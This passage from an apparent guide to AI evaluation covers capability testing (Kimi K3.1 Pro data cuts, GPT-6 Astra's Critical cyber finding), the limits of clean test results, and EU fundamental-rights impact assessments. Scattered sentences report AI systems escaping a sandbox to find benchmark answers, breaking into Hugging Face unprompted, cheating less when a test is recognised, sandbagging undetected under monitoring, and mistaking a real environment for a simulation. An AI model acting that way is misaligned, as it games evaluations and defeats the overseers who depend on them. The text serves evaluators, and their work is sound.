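| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Developers rarely publish a comparison with and without data cuts. This one is good evidence that the cuts worked to some extent, since the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The cuts also change the marginal-risk finding. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have outscored DeepSeek's model on this test and given attackers something better. As released, it scores lower. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

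The results are much less reassuring when Kimi K3 is the baseline. Without the cuts, later training would have added 57 points to K3's score, and the cuts reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points. The three-attempt limit also matters, because real attackers can keep trying. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the two versions of K3.1 Pro would succeed on about 54% and 43% of attempts, and both would solve more than 99% of the tasks within ten attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some gap would remain, but more attempts would probably narrow it.

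The cuts may also be easier to reverse than those in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training began, whereas K3.1 Pro starts from K3 and keeps whatever K3 had already learned. Someone with the downloaded weights could add security material back through further training. Moonshot has not published a test of how much training that would take.

Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the uncut version, but they can test the released model. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. On three new ranges, K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest range. This fits Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro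 trails the best closed models, though by months rather than years. The released model is still a capable hacking tool, so an assessment that gave full credit for "hazardous data removed" would be wrong.

Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. Attackers and defenders need much the same skill to find these flaws, so the cuts have probably also made K3.1 Pro somewhat less useful to defenders.

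A public data summary might not mention such a filter, because the EU form covers the removal of illegal content and most writing about software flaws is legal. AB 2013 would arguably require a developer to disclose the filter, since the law covers any modification of the datasets and the reason for it.

### Why data is indirect evidence

K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with far more training after the initial stage, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A reviewer who knew everything about K3's original data could still have failed to foresee the jump from 33% to 90% on the hacking test. Because later training can matter this much, the EU form covers all stages of training, and providers must update their summaries when they train a model further on new data. The form generally leaves out documents that a system looks up while running, although an incorrect policy manual in a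 hospital's search tool can cause as much damage as bad training data.

Even with an open-weight model, deployers may not see the training data. Moonshot published K3's weights and code but kept the training datasets private, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Deployers may find out even less when a model is built on another, because a firm that modifies someone else's model only has to summarise the data it added and refer to the original developer for the rest. The Polish model Bielik builds on a model from Mistral, and in January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues could find no summary from Mistral. A Polish city council that wanted to use Bielik could have read a decent account of the data added to make Bielik, but nothing about the data used to train Mistral's model. Its best option would have been to test Bielik on its own cases.

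Developers scrape the web for training data, and the web contains published test questions, often with answers. If these end up in the training data, which is known as contamination, the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They gave the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in a popular mathematics test and had it write the rest. It reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the questions, but for none of those in a test published after the model's release.

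Contamination inflates a score, and the effect on the assessment depends on what the score is used for. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model because it scored well on a leaked medical exam will overestimate the benefit. A laboratory whose model has memorised a test of dangerous biology may overestimate the risk, and may also miss a real increase in the next model because the score cannot rise further. Removing exact copies of the questions from the training data helps only partly, since translations and paraphrases can remain.

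The safest approach is to write new questions after the latest date of data collection and keep them private. Providers must state that date on the EU form. Testers also have to stop a model from looking up answers during the test. Constantin reports that in August Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and found a benchmark's answers online.

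## Capabilities

Training data gives only hints about what a system can do, so reviewers also ask for test results. A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a model that fails a task with one attempt and no tools may succeed with 100 attempts and a code editor. Reviewers record how well the system does its job and whether it has dangerous abilities, mainly in biology, chemistry, hacking and automated AI research. They also record how long the system can work without guidance, which tools it can use, and behavioural tendencies such as deception.

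The table compares the claim-ranking tool from earlier examples with GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The Astra entries come from OpenAI's own tests, most of them reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| What reviewers record | Claim-ranking tool | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Share of faulty claims it flags | Solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research |
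| Dangerous abilities | None worth testing | Wrote working attacks on unknown software flaws |
| Tendencies | Flags some groups' honest claims too often | Never took the bait in a test that tempted it to break into nearby systems |
| Autonomy | A caseworker chooses which claims to check | Worked for 29 hours on one attack without expert guidance |
| Tools | Reads claims but can't stop payments | Web access, debuggers and up to 64 helper agents |

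Giving an AI system access to tools can change its risk even when its ability stays the same. If the city let its system suspend payments, a bad ranking could cost somebody a month's rent before any caseworker saw it.

Abilities and tendencies need different tests. Testers measure an ability by pushing the model as hard as they can, and a tendency by giving it an opportunity to misbehave and watching what it does. OpenAI built a test of the second kind after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. It gave models the hardest tasks from that evaluation and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later added a caution to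 the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Accuracy and reliability in ordinary systems

Most systems under review are very different from Astra. For a claim-ranking tool, the reviewer needs to know how often it makes mistakes and who bears the consequences, not whether it can design a virus.

A single accuracy figure can hide both missed errors and false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 housing-benefit claims contain an error. The tool flags 240 claims, of which 30 contain an error, so it meets the agency's forecast of one in eight. It classifies 770 claims correctly, so it is 77% accurate. A program that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate but would find no errors. The tool's detection rate and false alarms are more informative. It finds 60% of the faulty claims, but 210 of its 240 flags are on correct claims, so a caseworker who treated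 a flag as proof of an error would be wrong seven times out of eight.

Reliability is how consistently a system performs from one occasion to the next. A reviewer can test this by submitting the same claim twice, rewording it or leaving a field blank, and seeing whether the ranking changes. Small error rates add up over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 20 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time, assuming errors are independent and nobody corrects them along the way.

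Developers often report benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of problems that people have checked. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* presents benchmarks as a way to find out whether models are capable and reliable enough for professional work. But benchmark scores are informative only about work that resembles the test. Epic's sepsis tool performed much worse at Michigan's hospital than Epic had reported, so deployers should still test a system on their own cases.

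The right summary of a test also depends on who will use the system. Irregular, a security lab that tested Astra for OpenAI, gave it ten long hacking tasks. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. A company that wanted Astra for routine security work would care about the average, since its staff would have to deal with the failures. An attacker who can keep trying until something works would care more about how many tasks Astra can solve at all.

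### Training compute as a substitute

Lawmakers wanted a way to identify powerful models before anyone had tested them, so they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk. California's frontier AI act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Developers build their own procedures around these definitions. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under either law.

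A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust them. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and put it over the threshold.

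Compute appeals to regulators because a developer knows roughly how much a model will use before training starts and can't easily dispute what the figure means. More compute has also generally produced more capable models, but the link is loose and weakens as developers get more out of each operation. Moonshot's data cuts lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score by almost ten points, which a count of operations wouldn't show. A small model trained only on biological data could be dangerous in that field and still fall far below both thresholds. Training compute also excludes the work a model does after release, such as Astra's 29-hour attack with dozens of helpers.

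Under the EU's rules, a provider whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but a poor predictor of what the examination will find. It doesn't help with a claim-ranking tool, which needs scrutiny because of how it is used.

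### A capability evaluation, step by step

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try hard to bring out its abilities. TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's biology tests, is an example of how developers design these evaluations.

Evaluators first identify a way someone could cause harm, then look for the step where people attempting it now fail. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for biology, the lower of its two, concerns a novice trying to produce a known pathogen. Written procedures are fairly easy to find, but experiments go wrong, and a novice often can't tell why. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with these problems, so a model that could diagnose failed experiments might remove the obstacle.

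To test that step, OpenAI asked scientists with relevant PhDs to write down procedures they had personally used in the lab. Anyone who had adapted a published procedure had to change several steps substantially, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The scientists introduced a mistake, described the failed result and asked what had gone wrong. The final test has 156 questions, three for each of 52 procedures.

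Testers then try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They may give it tools, more time to reason, several attempts and better instructions. They also have to account for refusals, because a model that declines to answer may still be capable of answering. Some developers test a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse. Others adjust the score. Astra scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, or 63.5% after adjusting for refusals. If OpenAI made the adjustment by leaving out refused questions, as the biosecurity group SecureBio did in its own tests of Astra, then Astra refused about a quarter of the questions.

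Twelve independent experts with PhDs took the same test to provide a human comparison. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold, and Astra scored well above it with or without the adjustment.

This is good evidence that Astra can diagnose failed experiments from an expert's written description. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do so for a novice, who might leave out the detail that explains the failure. To measure the effect on novices, evaluators can run an uplift trial, in which one group works with the model and another with only the internet. If 15 of 50 people finished a harmless stand-in task with the model and 5 of 50 finished it without the model, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers often rely on question sets instead.

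The last comparison, with the threshold, involves considerable judgement, even though the figures are given to three decimal places. For Critical, its higher biology threshold, OpenAI uses a test in which the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble. A simple method scores 0.288, and Astra scored 0.528. On expert advice, OpenAI set a preliminary pass mark of 0.600. If the mark had been 0.500, both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed. OpenAI set the pass marks for three newer tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says that setting these marks is difficult.

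### Astra and the Critical cybersecurity threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level, making it the first OpenAI model to receive the designation.

A model meets the threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human guidance, find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems in actual use and write exploits for them. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, an exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw, and a hardened system has extra protections. The second condition is that the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI's summary of its finding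 closely follows the first condition.

The automated tests were less conclusive than their scores suggested. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the older flaws from training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra clearly beat GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find.

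The strongest evidence came from experiments on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it for safety without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of a browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra did so in another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control.

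Outside tests by Irregular and two further tests by OpenAI show how large the step from GPT-5.6 Sol was.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: the seven hardest of these | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Irregular: long hacking tasks, average success | 27% | 59% |
| OpenAI: reverse engineering, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
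| OpenAI: software like that in its internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which appears to conflict with OpenAI's conclusion. The two may have used "hardened" differently, or Astra may have had more time and help from other agents in OpenAI's experiments. The published expert experiments cover one browser and one operating system, so extending the conclusion to "many" systems is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because Irregular also found zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. Waiting for proof across a long list of critical systems would also have meant developing the model for longer without the stricter controls.

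Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company began to act before the formal finding, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It released Astra two days after the finding, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

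### What a clean result can rule out

Evaluators often report that a model never succeeded. Suppose it fails a dangerous task in 100 independent attempts. To find the highest true success rate that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence, one looks for the rate *p* at which a run of 100 failures would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03

If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 3%. Testers can approximate this figure by dividing three by the number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average would still fail all 100 more than a third of the time, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts with it could expect about ten successes. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need around 30,000 attempts without a success.

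Small tests prove much less. If Irregular's seven hardest challenges were a random sample of such challenges, Astra's score of zero out of seven would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%. The same calculation applies to tendencies. Zero break-in attempts in 50 tests would be compatible with a rate of almost 6%. A reviewer who reads that a model "never" misbehaved should therefore ask how many times it had the chance.

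The attempts also have to be independent. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks give a reviewer less information than one attempt at each of 100, because a model that can't do a task will probably fail it every time. Even with 100 different tasks, all the attempts may fail for the same reason, such as a debugger that someone forgot to install. The formula accounts only for bad luck in sampling, not for a badly built test or for attackers who are better at using the model than the testers were.

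### From capability to risk

A model that can write a dangerous exploit causes no harm through misuse until someone with a motive gets access to it, gets past the safeguards and finds a vulnerable target. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic (2026). They have the same basic abilities, but the risks of each depend on who can use it and what its safeguards allow.

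Records of real misuse also show why the most capable model isn't always the most harmful one. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are more widely available than Mythos. Anthropic argues that AI's ability to develop exploits gets too much attention, and that attackers gain more from working faster and against more targets at every stage of an attack. If that is right, a threshold based on zero-days covers the most dramatic step but can miss much of the ordinary damage.

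Harm doesn't always require a malicious user. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without being told to. When a system acts on its own, a reviewer has to consider the model's abilities together with its tendencies and the tools it can use.

### Why tests can understate ability

Testers sometimes examine the wrong version of a model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of a dispute over Anthropic's Mythos Preview to this. Some benchmark results came from an early version whose hacking ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger.

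Weak elicitation is harder to spot because the result looks like an ordinary low score. A tester may allow too few attempts, stop the model too soon or use poor instructions. Removing refusals doesn't guarantee the best result. On a test of protein function, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, so OpenAI reported the higher figure. Faulty grading can also lower scores. OpenAI replaced the public grader for one hacking benchmark after finding that it couldn't reliably identify the cause of a flaw, which limited how high a model could score.

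A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. On impossible coding tasks, the model cheated much less when researchers presented the exercise as a test for cheating. Before that training, the same framing made little difference. Anthropic had set out to produce a cheating model, so the experiment doesn't show how common this behaviour is, but it shows that a good result on an obvious test can be misleading. OpenAI found a related weakness in its monitoring. When pushed to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection.

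The opposite error, in which a model mistakes a real environment for a simulation, can be just as serious. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's account of an evaluation in which Mythos 5 had to decide whether to publish a software package. The model worked out that publishing it would be a real attack if the environment was real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation" when it was not. After disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low.

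Tests also become too easy. Once most models score near 100%, a test can't distinguish a modest improvement from a huge one, a problem known as saturation. OpenAI retired two hacking tests for this reason before it assessed Astra. Saturation is a particular problem for automated AI research, where developers want early warning that models are speeding up the development of their successors. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were already saturated by the time of the company's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's case for very low risk relied on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. It had surveyed staff who used the model, but METR noted that one respondent had never directly answered the key question.

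Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that task-based evaluations no longer captured gains in capability, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). One replacement is CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff.

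Models can still improve their scores on CoBench, but Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. This lowers Mythos Preview's score in particular, so some of Model 2's eight-point lead may come from this exclusion. The scores also understate how much of the original work these models can do.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automated research. The company judged that its models had not reached it, though with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). To apply this threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which CoBench can't measure.

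## The people affected

The harm from a mistake depends heavily on who bears it, and testing the model alone can't show who that is. Reviewers need to know whom the system affects, usually more people than its sponsor expects. One example is software that transcribes and summarises conversations between benefit applicants and caseworkers, a use covered in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The caseworkers are the users, and the applicant is subject to the decision. If she mentions her ex-husband's drinking, he goes into the file as a bystander who has never heard of the software. The caseworkers are also affected as employees, because their manager could use the transcripts to compare how fast they work. If the software handles a regional accent badly, the community that speaks with that accent gets worse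 summaries than other applicants.

Some of these people can protect themselves. A film viewer who dislikes a service's suggestions can ignore them or cancel, but someone who needs benefits can't switch to another welfare office, and a prisoner or a seven-year-old has even less choice. Others could object but don't know there is anything to object to. Two organisations that use AI to search for information on asylum seekers' home countries told FRA that applicants aren't informed of this. One added that applicants who appeal therefore can't challenge the AI, only the omission of relevant sources. In education, one organisation told parents in a letter that its AI analyses of children's reading were "completely objective", and had no formal procedure for complaints about the results.

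Whether people know a tool is being used on them affects how far a reviewer can trust complaints as evidence. If claimants don't know the tool exists, an office's record of only three complaints is little evidence that it rarely goes wrong. A Spanish participant in FRA's discussions of police software asked, "how am I going to know how to complain?"

### Article 27, item by item

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some deployers to list the people affected in writing, as part of a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It covers the high-risk uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure. A city hall that ranks job applicants with AI will therefore have to do an assessment that isn't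 required of a supermarket chain using the same product.

The table sets out the six items listed in Article 27, with answers a European city might write for its claim-ranking tool.

| Item | What the deployer describes | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Its own processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | Each Monday the tool ranks new claims, and caseworkers choose 50 to check |
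| (b) | Period and frequency of use | Weekly, for two years |
| (c) | Categories of people and groups likely to be affected in this context | Claimants, their partners and children; seasonal workers in particular |
| (d) | Specific risks of harm to those groups, using the provider's information | Late payment after a wrong flag, then rent arrears |
| (e) | How human oversight will work, following the instructions for use | A caseworker reads the file before any payment stops |
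| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | An emergency payment within two days; a named official; a complaints line |

Item (d) depends on item (c), because the deployer need only look for harm to the groups it has named. A city that lists only "claimants" has no reason to consider children who change schools after an eviction. Item (d) also depends on information that the provider must give deployers, including how the system performs for specific groups. FRA advises deployers to use the assessment to check that they have received all of this information.

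Item (f) covers what happens after harm occurs. No item explicitly requires the deployer to say how it will prevent the harm, although FRA reads prevention as an essential part of assessing the risk. The article doesn't require the deployer to consult anyone either.

The deployer must finish the assessment before first using the system. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. It must update the answers if it considers that something has changed, so an office that doesn't look for changes will seldom have to update them. It must then notify the national market surveillance authority of the results, but Article 27 doesn't require it to wait for approval. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, calls the process a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond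 submitting the form. According to FRA, a summary must also go into a public EU database. The exceptions are law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where people are often least able to refuse.

The 2026 amendments replaced only paragraphs 4 and 5 of the article, leaving items (a) to (f) unchanged, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. Under the old paragraph 4, the rights assessment had to "complement" any data protection impact assessment that already met part of the duty. Deployers may now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment, and the new paragraph 5 requires the official questionnaire to allow for this. The amendments also moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were delayed.

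Cross-referencing saves work, but a data protection assessment focuses on the people whose data the system processes. The claimant's children may not appear in that data, so a city that copies its old answers into item (c) could easily leave them out.

The official questionnaire is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it. Public authorities that want to start earlier can follow ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which divides the work into five phases. Even a good form may not be enough. FRA cites a pilot of a similar Dutch questionnaire in which some participating government organisations lacked the expertise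 to complete such a process.

### Scale, scope and remediability

Human rights assessors usually judge severity by three properties set out in the commentary to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011). Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it reaches, and remediability is how fully anyone can restore those people to their previous position.

| | Wrongly stopped welfare payment | Poor film recommendation |
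|---|---|---|
| Scale | Rent, food and heating within weeks | A dull evening |
| Scope | Hundreds of people in one city | Possibly millions of viewers |
| Remediability | Back payment returns the money but not a lost home | The viewer picks another film |

Whether a harm can be remedied depends on how long it lasts. If the office restores a payment after three days, the claimant may have had a difficult few days. After three months she may have lost her flat, and paying her then won't get it back. An office can therefore make the same software error less severe by continuing to pay while it investigates. It can do this without the supplier's help, and reviewers should ask early whether it will.

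Scope is another name for exposure, so reviewers should count it only once. Multiplying by scope can also make many trivial harms outweigh a grave one. Suppose a wrongly stopped payment does 10,000 times as much harm as a poor film recommendation. Ten million poor recommendations would then add up to 10 million units of harm, and 650 stopped payments to only 6.5 million, making the film service the more urgent problem. Few people would accept this, and one way to avoid it is to consider the three properties separately.

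A method for EU-funded researchers applies a similar rule to different rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. A tool's low threat to a claimant's privacy therefore can't offset a serious threat to her right to social security. The method appears to come from *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert note that is not official EU guidance. Without a single figure for each system, reviewers can't compare two systems as easily.

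### What an average can hide

Averaging across people causes the same problem as averaging across rights. Suppose a tool that checks claims wrongly flags 5% of the 10,000 eligible people in one group and 15% of the 1,000 in a smaller group. That is 500 wrong flags in the larger group and 150 in the smaller one, for an overall rate of 5.9% (650 of 11,000). The overall rate is close to the larger group's because that group includes most of the people. But an eligible person in the smaller group is three times as likely to be wrongly flagged, and the group receives 23% of the wrong flags with only 9% of the people.

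An update can lower the average rate of wrong flags and still widen the gap between groups. If the larger group's rate fell to 4% and the smaller group's rose to 20%, the tool would make 600 wrong flags instead of 650. The supplier could truthfully advertise an improvement, although 50 more people in the smaller group would be wrongly flagged.

Reporting results by group is a clear improvement, but someone still has to choose which rate to report. Suppose the tool also processes claims from ineligible people and flags half of those claims in each group.

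| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Eligible people wrongly flagged | 500 | 150 |
| Ineligible people | 1,000 | 300 |
| Ineligible people rightly flagged | 500 | 150 |
| Share of eligible people flagged | 5% | 15% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 50% |

The tool treats the two groups identically in the last row and shows a threefold gap in the row before it, and both results are correct. Suppose the developer closed that gap by cutting the smaller group's rate to 5%, and the tool still caught half of that group's ineligible claimants. Then only 25% of the flags on the smaller group would be wrong, compared with 50% in the larger one. Because the groups have different shares of ineligible people, closing the gap in one row opens a gap in the other.

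The share of eligible people who are flagged is the better measure of harm, because it is an honest claimant's risk of being flagged. The share of flags that are wrong matters more to a caseworker deciding how far to trust a flag. An employer who uses hiring software told FRA that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories", which is a good reason to choose the measure before anyone has seen the results.

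A group's figure is itself an average, so the smaller group's 15% could combine 8% for 500 men and 22% for 500 women. An expert on recruitment software told FRA that correcting one bias can bring out or increase another, and that this is especially hard to manage for people who belong to two groups, such as women from a migrant background. Dividing people into ever smaller groups doesn't fully solve the problem, because each group then has fewer people to measure.

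### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam decided whether to keep Smart Check, its welfare model, based on the model's error rates for different groups. Guo, Geiger and Braun write that the model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The developers deliberately left out nationality, gender and age.

Even without them, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often in early tests. This can happen because other facts, such as a short benefit history, can be more common in one group than another. Reweighting the training examples largely closed the gap in testing. On live applications, however, the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead, and the city dropped the project.

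An overall accuracy figure could have hidden both problems. The reversal also shows how fragile a correction can be when it rests on few cases. The 3,400 past investigations behind Smart Check shrink quickly to small groups once analysts set some aside for testing, keep only the applicants who had done nothing wrong, and divide those by nationality and gender. If a test contains 40 such people from one group and the model flags six, the measured rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. A gap between two groups of that size could disappear or reverse in the next batch by chance alone.

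The city was probably right to stop. It had set out to build a fair model, and it could not predict which group the next version would disadvantage. But stopping didn't make the selection of applicants fair, because caseworkers still had to decide whom to investigate. Caseworkers can be biased too, and a city won't find out whether they are more biased than its software if it measures only the software.

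### Bias tests need sensitive data

Amsterdam could compare results by nationality because it knew its applicants' nationality. Many organisations don't have the data for such a comparison, or aren't sure they may use it. The GDPR restricts "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Discrimination on these same grounds is illegal. A company in the employment field told FRA that this "creates a paradox", because proving that it doesn't discriminate requires data it is supposed to avoid.

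Some organisations use a stand-in, known as a proxy. One supplier of recruitment software tests for ethnic bias using nationality, since CVs seldom mention ethnicity, but admits that nationality is not a very good substitute. Such a test counts a Dutch citizen whose parents came from Morocco as Dutch, so it could miss discrimination against her.

Proxies also cause bias, because a postcode can indicate ethnicity or income even when the model isn't given either. One employer removes applicants' addresses and uses their distance from the workplace instead. An expert told FRA that one way to check for remaining proxies is to try to predict each candidate's gender from the data that is left. If the prediction works, the data still contains proxies for gender. This check requires knowing the candidates' gender, which brings back the original difficulty.

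Providers of high-risk AI systems already had a legal basis for using special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends that legal basis to deployers and to other AI systems, on the ground that those systems can cause discrimination too. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences.

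The new Article 4a allows this use only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The organisation must secure the data, limit who can see it, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends. The organisation also must not give other parties access, which could make it difficult to hand the records to an outside auditor.

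The article gives deployers permission but does not require them to test, so an office that would rather not know its error rates by ethnicity can leave them unmeasured. A reviewer who reads "we found no evidence of bias" should ask which groups the office compared, how many people were in each, and how it knew which group each person belonged to.

### How organisations assess rights in practice

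FRA's findings on what happens without a legal duty are fairly discouraging. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers conducted 38 interviews with developers, deployers and experts about AI systems used in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The systems were used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. None of the developers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly examined data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks.

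Awareness of discrimination had grown since FRA's earlier study in 2020, but interviewees often overlooked the right most relevant to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and nobody in public benefits mentioned the right to social security, though one developer in public benefits did bring up loss of income. These omissions matter because a school that thinks only about privacy may protect a child's reading scores without ever asking how the child would be affected if the scores were wrong for three years.

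Some organisations relied on informal assurances. One deployer working in asylum described the protection of applicants' rights as an "unspoken premise" of its work. Another used a tool to assess prisoners, including their risk of violence, and said two audits had found no bias in the variables. An outside expert told FRA that the same tool appeared to systematically rate Roma prisoners as higher risk. FRA doesn't settle the disagreement. Both statements could be true, because an audit can find no bias in any single variable and still miss the variables' combined effect on a group.

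Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard. It was mostly unclear why they had chosen their safeguards or whether anyone had tested them. When asked what would help, many wanted a template or checklist. One deployer in the asylum field wanted something more practical than "confirmation bias is bad", which they already knew.

Thirty-eight interviews are too few to establish how common these habits are across Europe, and they took place before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applied. But organisations that agree to discuss fundamental rights with an EU agency are probably more careful than average, so the finding that none had a structured method is hard to attribute to sampling chance. It also suggests that the quality of the Commission's questionnaire will matter a great deal, because many deployers have no method of their own.

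### When consultation changes something

Records show who applied for a benefit, what the office decided and who appealed, but not who gave up halfway through the form, who was too frightened to open the letter, or who borrowed from family to get through the month. The people affected know these things, and some of what they know matters directly for judging severity. If most claimants have no savings, a two-week delay is far more serious than an official on a monthly salary might assume.

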